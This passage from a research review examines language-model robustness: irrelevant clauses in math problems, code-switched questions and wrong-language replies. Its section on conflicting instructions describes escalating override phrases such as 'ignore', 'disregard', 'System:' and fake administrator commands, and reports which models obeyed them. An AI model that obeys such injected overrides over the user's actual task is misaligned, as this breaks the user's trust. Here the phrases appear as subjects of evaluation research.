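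| Unanswerable question | 69.5 (3) | 66.2 (3) | 70.9 (3) | 76.8 (5) |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled paraphrases, noise, layout changes and irrelevant sentences well at every level. GPT-4o-mini's score fell sharply even at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. Oddly, such padding lowered its score by 24 points, while Phi-4-mini, a weaker model, did better with padding than without. One possible reason is that the padded set contains more easy problems, since the checks accepted more variants of some problems than of others. Phi-4-mini's prompt also required a worked solution, while the other three models' prompt required only the final number in JSON.

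The edits in the last row of the table deliberately make the question impossible to answer, so the model should decline. They therefore do not measure prompt sensitivity, but they do affect Golsefid's overall results. At level 5, where the question rests on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7 to 8 per cent of the time. This is the main reason o4-mini's accuracy over all types of change falls to 65 per cent at that level.

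### Conflicting instructions

All four models collapsed when an added instruction contradicted the task. The levels here measure how forceful the instruction is:

1. a mild suggestion, with words such as "perhaps"
2. a hint to use the wrong operation
3. an open override, such as "ignore" or "disregard"
4. a command that claims authority, with words such as "System:" or "you must"
5. a command that claims to come from an administrator.

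GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the wrong hint and Phi-4-mini at the claim of authority, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse until level 5. Each level had only about 120 tests on average, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of around four points, and a collapse point could easily be off by a level.

The stronger instructions probably don't preserve the meaning of the request. Someone given a problem and then told to disregard it could reasonably obey the later instruction. Golsefid accepts only the answer to the original problem, so the test measures which instruction a model follows. Levels 4 and 5 also resemble deliberate attacks more than careless wording. GPT-4o-mini's failure at level 2 is more relevant to ordinary use, because a user who misunderstands a problem might well suggest the wrong operation.

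### Pattern-matching or assumed relevance

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. They suggest that the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them. A model that imitates the solutions of similar problems would then try to turn every statement into an operation. It would take a remark that some kiwis are smaller as a cue to subtract, whereas a solver who understood counting would ignore their size. The models also tended to multiply when a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context.

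They also cite the lower scores that followed when only names and numbers were changed, but this evidence is weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the 25 models with a method that accounts for the 50 versions of each problem being related. Only eight models had a statistically significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after controlling for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. The other models may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems can miss a real drop of a few points. The re-test did not cover irrelevant clauses, where most of the losses are far too large to be due to chance.

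The main objection to the clause test is that the added clause changes the meaning of the problem. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to give as much information as is needed. In relevance theory, as *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) summarises it, a listener accepts the first interpretation that meets this expectation. If someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five were small, the obvious reason for mentioning it is that the small ones don't count, so a competent reader might also answer 185.

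*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post published the same month as the paper, made this argument and tested it on ChatGPT. When the prompt said that the question came from an intelligence test, and that such tests may include irrelevant information to mislead, ChatGPT answered 190. This is a single reply, and the prompt nearly reveals that some of the information is irrelevant. Still, it suggests that the model could identify the relevant information once the prompt described the kind of question.

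But the assumption that every number is relevant can't explain all the errors. Liam's problem gives today's prices and asks what he should pay now, so no sensible reading makes last year's prices relevant. In a GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which costs $48 a year. When a sentence about how often her neighbour buys shampoo was added, Codex answered $96 with one prompt and $960 with another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant context also made models' arithmetic less accurate, whereas a reader who wrongly assumes that a number is relevant should still calculate correctly.

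The two explanations also overlap. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes a 1980 study of a problem that asks for a captain's age but gives only unrelated numbers. In that study, 78 per cent of the first- and second-graders combined the numbers anyway, for example by adding 26 and 10. They may have assumed that numbers in a school problem are there for a reason, which is itself a pattern learned from school problems. A model could have learned it the same way.

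### The clause test on newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) directly tests the relevance argument. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems containing irrelevant clauses, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of these as truly irrelevant. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the problems in March 2026.

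With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original experiment, but with only the 117 accepted ones it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the re-test used the version that was current in 2024, so improvements in the model can't explain why its 32-point loss almost disappeared. The most likely reason is the choice of clauses, which may also explain why o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so well on Golsefid's checked sentences.

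The filter is the weak point. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, though few readers would use that figure for this season's bags. It accepted one about unpaid days that Luis took off in an earlier month, which seems no clearer. If a model rejects exactly the clauses that mislead models, the remaining problems will look easy whether or not the rejected ones were ambiguous. This is less of a concern because Claude Opus 4.6 applied a looser standard, keeping 36 per cent of the clauses, and there was still no significant drop. A better check would be to give the rejected problems to people and count how many use the extra number.

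Experiments in Bangla found larger losses. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 per cent on problems for grades 6 to 8. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that models trained for extended reasoning lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla problems with distracting information, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. In Golsefid's English test, irrelevant sentences did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The larger losses in Bangla may be due to the language, harder problems, or added clauses that a reader could fairly take as relevant.

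## Mixing two languages in one question

Many bilingual people use two languages in one sentence. A reader who knows both can answer a mixed question as easily as any other, but language models often have more difficulty. In *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2026) review 327 studies of code-switching and conclude that most models still have trouble with mixed input. Yet in some experiments, mixing languages raised accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A model's score on mixed questions usually lies between its score in English and its score in the other language, so mixing looks harmful compared with English and helpful compared with a language the model handles less well.

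### Replacing nouns under grammatical rules

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested mixing other languages into English and English into other languages. They used MMLU, Belebele (questions about short passages) and XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). In the main experiment, they replaced nouns in English text with Arabic, French, German or Chinese ones. For Belebele, they changed both the passage and the question.

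Two linguistic theories determined which nouns could be replaced with their translations. For example, the French for "She sold the house to her brother" is "Elle a vendu la maison à son frère", so replacing one noun gives "She sold the maison to her brother".

- The equivalence constraint, which the linguist Shana Poplack proposed in 1978, holds that people switch languages only where the word order of both fits. English and French both put "the" before "house" and the brother after it, so this switch is fine. "She sold the white maison" breaks the rule, because French puts "white" after the noun.
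- The matrix language frame model, which Carol Myers-Scotton published in 1993, holds that the embedded language contributes only content words, never grammatical ones. "She sold the maison" fits, because English still supplies "the" and the past tense. "She sold la house" does not, because "la" is a grammatical word from the embedded language.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the mixed text by replacing each suitable noun in the English sentence with a placeholder, then filling the placeholders with the matching words from a translation. Its prompt included instructions to follow both theories and to leave common expressions alone. Bilingual readers who compared samples preferred Claude's text to GPT-4o's in 52 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the language, but they judged only how natural the text sounded. Mohamed and colleagues describe no check that the mixed questions kept their original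 answers, so some of the losses may come from damaged questions.

### Losses in English and gains in other languages

Eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the questions. Foreign nouns lowered the accuracy of every model in every language, by 5.6 points on average. Llama 70B scored 70 per cent when the questions were entirely in English, 66 per cent when the nouns were in Arabic or German, and 67 per cent when they were in French or Chinese.

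The researchers then did the reverse, putting English nouns into text in the other four languages. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in seven and fell in one. The largest gain was Mistral 7B's in Arabic, from 35 to 48 per cent. ALLaM 7B, a model built for Arabic, gained only one point in Arabic.

Mohamed and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between English and the other languages, but comparing all four conditions suggests a simpler explanation. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers across the three benchmarks.

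| Model and language | Other language only | Other language with English nouns | English with foreign nouns | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 35 | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| ALLaM 7B, Arabic | 51 | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 61 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama 70B, Chinese | 64 | 66 | 67 | 70 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 68 | 68 | 65 | 69 |

In the first four rows, both kinds of mixed question score between the all-English and all-Arabic versions. Adding Arabic words to an English question makes it more like an Arabic one, which these models answer less well. Adding English words to an Arabic question raises the score.

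In the last row, by contrast, Qwen 72B does almost as well in French as in English, but three points worse on English with French nouns than on French alone. Here the mixing itself seems to lower the score. English with foreign nouns scored below the wholly foreign version in only five of the 32 combinations, all involving the two largest models. In smaller models, poor knowledge of the other language probably hides this effect.

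### Random switching and more than two languages

In a second version, Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20 per cent of the words at random, without regard to grammar. The average loss was 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.6 for nouns, although they had expected larger losses because such text is less like the training data. Llama 70B scored 67 or 68 per cent, a point or two higher than with the grammatical switches in most languages.

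Following the grammatical rules therefore did not measurably reduce the losses, and broken grammar is unlikely to be their main cause. The test can't rule out some effect of grammar, though. Random selection also picks words like "of", which matter less to the answer than nouns do, so the benefit of losing fewer important words could have offset any harm from broken grammar. The two versions also replaced different numbers of words.

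The choice of language also mattered less than expected. Arabic caused the largest average loss, 6.9 points, followed by German at 5.6, French at 5.0 and Chinese at 4.9. Mohamed and colleagues had predicted larger losses for languages more distant from English, which held for Arabic but not for Chinese.

Adding more languages did not always lower scores further. On MMLU, the models averaged 64 per cent in English, 58 per cent when the foreign nouns came from Arabic and Chinese, 58 per cent with French and German, and 57.5 per cent with all four. Llama 3B scored slightly higher with all four languages than with French and German alone. This makes sense if the loss depends mostly on how many English words are replaced, because using more languages does not replace more words.

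Random switching gives a similar result across a larger set of languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) built CodeMixQA from a checked version of SimpleQA. They mixed English with twelve languages and added romanised versions for four of them, making sixteen variants. GPT-5.2 wrote each question in four styles, and native speakers rated samples for naturalness from 1 to 5. The models' scores are F1 values out of 100, averaged over eleven models.

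| Style of mixing | Models' score | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 16.9 | not rated |
| Random switches | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| Natural switches, no fixed grammar | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| English grammar | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Grammar of the other language | 14.4 | 3.9 |

The models did only marginally better on the version with English grammar, which people found least natural, probably because the models are more familiar with English grammar. People rated the "random" style more natural, so GPT-5.2 had apparently made the switches between languages smoother than random ones would be.

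Grammar does seem to matter in one task, detecting satire. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) compares mixed sentences with Romanian originals. Random switching reduced the F1 score by up to 18.8 per cent, with the largest drop in Gemma 3 27B. A method that preserved sentence structure lowered the score by less than 5 per cent for almost every model, and hardly at all for GPT-6 Luna. Satire depends on tone and exact wording, so random replacement may remove the words that mark a sentence as satirical, which would make the task harder for human readers too.

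### How the baseline changes the verdict

A rough formula shows how the same result can look like harm or help. Let $E$ be a model's accuracy in English, $N$ its accuracy in the other language, and $s$ the share of the question's important content that is in the other language. If $c$ is the cost of mixing itself, the accuracy on mixed questions is about

$$M=(1-s)E+sN-c.$$

The loss compared with English and the gain compared with the other language are then

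$$E-M=s(E-N)+c,\qquad M-N=(1-s)(E-N)-c.$$

Suppose half of each question is in each language, and mixing lowers the score to two points below the average of the model's scores in the two languages. A model that scores 70 per cent in English and 30 in the other language would score 48 on mixed questions, which is 22 points below its English score but 18 above its score in the other language. If it scored 68 in the other language, its mixed score would be 67, below both. Real questions are less regular, since a single name can matter more than all the other words together.

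The importance of names may explain the most favourable result for mixing. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions, such as which continent the Arab League is in. Their benchmark, IndicKLAR, contains 2,619 questions in English and in each of 18 Indian languages. Eleven of the languages also have a mixed version, which uses English content words in an Indian-language sentence. Native speakers checked the templates for the mixed versions.

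Three of the larger open models tested, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, were up to 50 points less accurate in the Indian languages than in English. With mixed questions, the average gap was only about 5 points. Because the first figure is the largest gap and the second is an average, the typical improvement was smaller than 45 points. The mixed questions keep names and other key words in English, which probably helps a model recall facts it learned from English text.

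Some of the 50-point gap may also come from the test's set-up. The three solved examples in each prompt were in English, but the expected answer to a Bengali question was in Bengali. A reply counted as correct if it matched the beginning of the expected answer, or if the expected answer matched the beginning of the reply. A model that followed the examples and gave the right name in English could therefore be marked wrong.

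Commercial models show the same order with smaller gaps. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three such models on 2,879 questions. All three scored highest in English, lower on mixed questions and lowest in the other language. Compared with English, scores fell by between 1.9 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 7.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on mixed questions, and by between 3.5 and 19.1 points on questions wholly in the other language.

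An experiment on Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, seems at first to contradict this pattern. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) gave three small models a passage and a question about it. A program made the Hinglish versions by replacing content words in Hindi text with English words from a dictionary, with a target of 40 per cent. The table shows the percentage of answers that Singh counted as faithful to the passage.

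| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9 | under 1 | under 1 |

Hinglish questions produced far more false answers than English ones, but no more than Hindi ones. Singh therefore attributes the gap to Hindi rather than to mixing the two languages.

The scoring makes even that conclusion uncertain. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A correct answer in English shares no words with a reference in Hindi, so it would not count as faithful. Mistral's rate of under 1 per cent is so low that the scoring probably explains part of it. The English and Hindi sets also differ, because the Hindi set includes questions from an additional benchmark.

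Singh mainly wanted to know whether a simple classifier could detect false answers from a model's internal activations. Classifiers trained on English or Hindi worked well on Hinglish. Given one false and one faithful answer, they would correctly identify the false one 88 to 99 per cent of the time. But if the labels partly reflect which language a model replied in, a classifier may have learned to detect the language instead of falsehood.

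### Which languages, scripts and models lose most

Mixing English with a language that is rare in training data usually lowers accuracy more than mixing it with a common one. For *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo mix English with eleven languages in MMLU questions and answer options. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three models and five of the languages.

| Language mixed with English | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Llama-2-70B |
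|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 77.2 | 61.5 |
| Spanish | 86.3 | 79.7 | 60.0 |
| Chinese | 83.0 | 73.8 | 46.8 |
| Hindi | 82.1 | 74.6 | 44.6 |
| Arabic | 80.4 | 71.9 | 40.2 |
| Tamil | 70.8 | 62.2 | 39.1 |

Spanish makes up 4.6 per cent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training, and Tamil 0.04 per cent. A language's share is only loosely related to performance, since GPT-4o did worse with Arabic than with Hindi, although Arabic is more common in Common Crawl.

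The apparent gains from Spanish are probably not real. Yang and Chai took the English score from a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, so the mixed questions may have been a little easier. They also did not test the models on questions wholly in Spanish or Tamil, so their results can't show whether the English words helped.

Scores fell less on the mixed version of GSM8K. GPT-4o scored 92.5 per cent in English and averaged 90.3 per cent over four mixtures. Mixing languages may affect arithmetic problems less because the numbers are the same in every language.

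CodeMixQA also has only an English baseline. Winata and colleagues report that mixing reduced scores by an average of about 11 per cent of their original value. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8. It scored lowest, 33.6, on questions mixed with Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. But native speakers rated these questions only 2.5 to 2.7 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so part of that loss reflects bad questions. Questions mixed with Chinese received a rating close to 5, and GPT-4.1 still lost four points on them.

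Winata and colleagues found that romanising the Indian languages had no consistent effect. On Bengali mixed with English, romanising the Bengali raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 7.4 to 9.7 but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 17.7 to 11.8. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 on Hindi mixtures in either script.

The romanised questions in IndicKLAR also indicate that familiar words help a model more than familiar letters do. When Mazumder and colleagues romanised a question without adding English, accuracy improved much less than when they mixed in English words. Accuracy on the mixed questions was 10 to 20 per cent higher than on both the romanised and the original versions.

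Questions in the original scripts also tend to break into more tokens. Across the 18 languages, accuracy fell as token sequences got longer, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.72. These correlations don't show that length causes the errors, since a language that is rare in the training data is likely both to split into more tokens and to be harder for the model.

**Romanised and mixed instructions.** Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested newer models on instructions that were both romanised and mixed. Their benchmark has 100 examples for each of seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and the detection of toxic text. They mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels of intensity.

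Task accuracy is the percentage of correct labels or final answers, averaged over the seven tasks. The performance gap at level $k$ is the accuracy in English minus the accuracy on the mixed version:

$$\mathrm{PG}_k=A_{\text{English}}-A_k.$$

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four languages, and the gap in percentage points at the highest level. A positive gap means that mixing lowered accuracy.

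| Model | English | Low mixing | Medium mixing | High mixing | Gap at high mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 7.3 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 4.0 |

Sarvam-30B's training on Indian languages gave it no advantage by this measure. Claude and Gemini lost about 5 points at the lowest level of mixing and only about 2 more at the highest. The further drop may be small partly because the levels are closer together than their names suggest. Das and colleagues call them 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but on average 25, 29 and 36 per cent of words were replaced.

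The instructions may also explain part of the gap. The prompt told models to reply in the language and script of the input, so in the mixed versions they had to write mixed text as well as read it. Here too, there is no comparison with questions wholly in Hindi or Tamil.

Das and colleagues found that more mixing lowered accuracy on Indi-RomCoM, while Winata and colleagues report that denser mixing went with smaller losses on CodeMixQA. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure mixing differently. In Indi-RomCoM, more mixing means that more English words are replaced by Indian ones. CodeMixQA uses an index that rises as the two languages become more evenly balanced, whichever is dominant. Its Japanese questions have an index of 0.20 with Japanese grammar and 0.63 with English grammar, so a denser mixture can contain more English.

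Larger models are not always less affected by mixed languages. In the experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, the two largest models lost less than 4 points on average with foreign nouns, while the smaller ones lost 5 to 9. On CodeMixQA, however, GPT-OSS lost about 6 points at both 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OLMo 3 32B lost almost nothing, but its English score was only 7.6, so it could not have dropped much.

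### Asking for program code in mixed language

Programmers also give instructions in mixed language. Sheokand and Sawant (2025) tested this with a different benchmark that is also called *CodeMixBench*. They rewrote the descriptions of 1,140 Python tasks in romanised Hindi mixed with English and left the code unchanged. Seventeen open models with up to 15 billion parameters each wrote one program per task. On average, the share of programs that passed every test fell from 35 per cent in English to 29 and 26 per cent at two levels of mixing.

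| Model | English | Level 0.6 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 48.8 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 27.7 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 50.9 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 38.8 | 31.4 |

Sheokand and Sawant call level 0.9 heavy mixing and conclude that heavier mixing does more damage. But they define the level as the share of replaceable words that stay in English, so prompts at level 0.9 contain less Hindi than those at 0.6. If the definition is right, some models did worse with more English, contrary to the results of most of the other experiments.

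The scores also fall into two oddly distinct groups. Six models, including OpenCoder and Llama-3.1, did about as well at level 0.6 as in English, then lost 5 to 13 points at level 0.9. The other eleven scored almost the same at levels 0.6 and 0.9. Sheokand and Sawant attribute the six models' robustness at level 0.6 to their training data, but such a clear split could also come from a difference in how they ran the tests. The drop from English to level 0.9 is better evidence that mixed descriptions make these tasks harder, because it appears in all seventeen models. But the tests included no descriptions wholly in Hindi, so the drop could still come from the models' weak Hindi rather than from the mixing.

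### Warnings, silent translation and extra training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the text is mixed. Before each question, Mohamed and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in code-switched text, named the two languages and repeated the answers it could give. The table shows percentage accuracy on English with Chinese nouns.

| Model | English, no warning | Mixed, no warning | Mixed, with warning |
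|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 69 | 65 | 72 |
| Qwen 7B | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 59 | 51 | 47 |
| Llama 3B | 54 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 67 | 50 |

With the warning, Qwen 72B did better on mixed questions than it had on English ones. But the English questions came without the warning, and repeating the permitted answers might have raised the English score too, so the comparison doesn't show that the warning eliminated the drop in performance from mixing languages.

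The warning more likely lowered the Llama models' scores by disturbing the form of their answers than by making the questions harder to understand. Llama 70B answered two-thirds of the mixed questions correctly without the warning, and being told that the questions were mixed should not make them harder to read. Mohamed and colleagues adapted a standard testing program that normally uses log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can make a model look much worse when only the text around a question changes.

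Mazumder and colleagues had more success with questions wholly in an Indian language. They told the model to silently turn the question into English or a mixed form and write only the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 18 per cent for languages related to Hindi and 14 per cent for Tamil and its relatives. Some of the smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters, did no better or did worse. The gains don't prove that a model translates the question, since the instruction might help in some other way.

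Solved examples in mixed language help less. In Indi-RomCoM, three of them raised accuracy by 7 to 8 per cent but hardly changed the gap with English. Das and colleagues conclude that models learn from the examples how to reply, but don't get better at understanding mixed text.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, recovered part of the loss in Llama 8B. Mohamed and colleagues made about 14,600 examples from transcripts of TED talks. In each, the model was given an English passage and its translation and had to write a mixed version. It practised writing mixed text but not answering questions about it. Fine-tuning recovered 4 of the 11 points of accuracy lost with Arabic nouns and 3 of the 7 lost with French nouns. In the version published in 2026, Mohamed and colleagues call the gains "modest but reliable". They did not train a comparison model on English-only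 text from the same talks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training in general.

Das and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on mixed-language versions of their seven tasks. Both then gave the exact expected answer about 86 per cent of the time. Before this training, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, had scored only 50 per cent even in English. Most of the improvement must therefore come from learning the tasks and the expected form of the answers, which training on English examples might have taught just as well.

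## Replies in the wrong language

The experiments on mixed-language questions mostly measured whether an answer was right, but a correct answer is useless to someone who can't read it. For example, a user who reads only Chinese might ask in Chinese how to clean and look after chopsticks. If the model replies with sound advice in English, the user has to ask again.

A reply can also change language partway. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, asked GPT-5.1 in English about recent advances in artificial intelligence that have affected medicine and finance, but wrote the names of the three fields in Korean. The reply opened with a sentence mostly in English, then switched to Korean at the first heading. Researchers call both kinds of failure language confusion.

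### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The chopsticks question comes from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure such failures. The benchmark covers 15 languages (English, German, Russian, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese). In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and implicitly expects a reply in the same language. Another 4,500 prompts are in English but ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages, for example with "Reply in Turkish".

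A program identifies the language of each line of a reply, skipping lines of four words or fewer. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies with no line in the wrong language. The word-level pass rate then looks for stray words in the replies that passed. If $R$ is the set of all replies, $E_L$ those with a wrong line and $E_W$ those with a stray word, the two rates are

$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}.$$

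If 20 of 100 replies contain a line in the wrong language, the pass rate for lines is 80 per cent. If 8 of the other 80 contain a stray word from another language, the pass rate for words is 90 per cent, because it is calculated only on those 80. To find stray words in languages such as Arabic and Chinese, the program looks for English words from a dictionary. In languages with the Latin alphabet, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German reply.

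*TLPO* (2026) instead uses "word pass rate" for the share of all words that are in the right script. If every reply has 100 words and one of them is in the wrong script, that rate is 99 per cent, while the 2024 rate is zero.

The table shows line-level pass rates in per cent. All the Llama models are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Reply in the prompt's language | English prompt, reply in another language |
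|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 tended to reply in English. Neither passed on any of the Korean prompts, though Llama 3 passed on 95.5 per cent of the Portuguese ones. Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models. They stopped every reply at 100 tokens, so the test can't detect a switch of language after that point.

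Complex requests failed more often. When asked in English to reply in another language, GPT-4o passed on 97.4 per cent of one set of simple prompts but only 82.1 per cent of the complex ones. Prompt length made no clear difference. Command R passed about 85 per cent of the time when the language instruction stood apart at the beginning or end of the prompt, but 69 per cent when it was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean". This gap looks like prompt sensitivity, but the requests themselves also differed between the groups.

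### English-heavy instruction tuning

Llama 2's base model showed no such bias towards English. On six languages, including Korean and Arabic, it passed 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.0 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that tuning on mostly English data was the cause, and tested this by tuning the base model of Command R in different ways. They first trained it on requests with good replies, then on human preferences between replies. The table shows the results when the reply should be in the prompt's language.

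| Further training | Line-level pass rate (%) | Word-level pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| English requests and replies | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| The same, then English preferences | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Multilingual requests and replies | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| The same, then multilingual preferences | 98.9 | 93.4 |

Tuning on English alone made the problem worse, while tuning on a mixture that was still 90 per cent English almost eliminated it at line level. English-only tuning is the best-tested of the proposed causes, because the experiment changed the training data and measured the result. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in a smaller model. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, but a version with multilingual tuning scored near-perfectly.

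Multilingual tuning didn't help when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. After training on requests and replies, the line-level rate was 78 per cent with either kind of data, perhaps because the model mainly needs to follow an English instruction.

Five solved examples raised the untuned model's line-level rate from 86 to 99 per cent when the reply should be in the prompt's language, and from 1 to 95 per cent when an English prompt specified another language. But a single example lowered the tuned Command R's rate from 98.6 to 68.3 per cent when the reply should be in the prompt's language. The examples were in a different language from the expected reply, and the tuned model probably used their language as a cue for its own reply.

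### Near-ties between words of two languages

Stray words may have a simpler cause. If the next word could plausibly be in either of two languages, a random draw will sometimes pick the wrong one. In an invented example from Marchisio and colleagues, a model has to continue "the quick brown". Its scores $z_i$ are 0.75 for "fox", 0.20 for "dog", −0.10 for "cube", −0.20 for the Chinese word for "fox" and −0.30 for "after". At temperature $T$, the probabilities are

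$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Command R's default settings then use nucleus sampling, which keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches at least 0.75 and discards the rest. At $T=0.3$, "fox" alone has a probability of 0.775, so the program always picks it. At $T=1$, "fox", "dog" and "cube" together reach only 0.73, so the program also keeps the Chinese word and picks it 16 per cent of the time.

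Marchisio and colleagues looked for such near-ties in 15 Chinese replies from Command R, which contained nine switches to English. At the switches, the model was choosing among an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, was 1.23 at the switches and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine switches from one model are weak evidence, and they don't show that more even probabilities cause switching.

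Random sampling causes many of the stray foreign words, but not all. On prompts in six languages with non-Latin scripts, Command R's word-level pass rate fell from 97.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 86.5 per cent at a temperature of 1. The rates for Japanese and Chinese fell to about 75 per cent. Greedy decoding still produced some stray words because the foreign word was sometimes the most probable one. Temperature had much less effect on whole lines. Across all the temperature and nucleus settings, the line-level pass rate for replies in the prompt's language stayed between 96.8 and 98.9 per cent.

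*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) points out that many good replies need more than one language, so a program that blocked every token from another language would spoil them. A Chinese answer about programming may have to include "Python" and lines of code, and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches.

### Prompts that mix two languages

The Language Confusion Benchmark has no prompts that mix languages. In *A Two-Way Street*, a survey from October, Mazumder and Anil (2026) cite Oh and colleagues for the finding that models often answer such prompts in the wrong language. Users rarely say which language they want. Oh and colleagues found that users did so in only 45 of 335 mixed Korean and English conversations with ChatGPT-style assistants.

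In their main test, Oh and colleagues inserted Korean nouns into English questions and English nouns into Korean ones. Six annotators judged which language the reply should be in, and the researchers kept the prompts on which at least two agreed. The expected language was the matrix language, the one into which the nouns were inserted. For over 92 per cent of the prompts, the annotators said a reply in the other language would bother them enough that they would specify the language next time or reject the reply.

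A reply counts as correct if most of its sentences are in the expected language, so a few foreign words don't make it incorrect. The table shows what percentage of replies were in English when the question was in English but contained foreign nouns.

| Model | Korean nouns | Chinese nouns | Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
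| EXAONE 4 32B | 49.0 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 54.3 | 32.5 | 31.5 |

When a Korean, Chinese or Indonesian question contained English nouns, the models replied in the language of the question over 97 per cent of the time in 12 of the 15 combinations. Llama 2 had the opposite bias and answered Korean questions in English. The two commercial models did worst with Korean and did not do well with the other languages, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at this. The annotators checked only the Korean prompts, but a few doubtful prompts could not explain a rate as low as 8.8 per cent.

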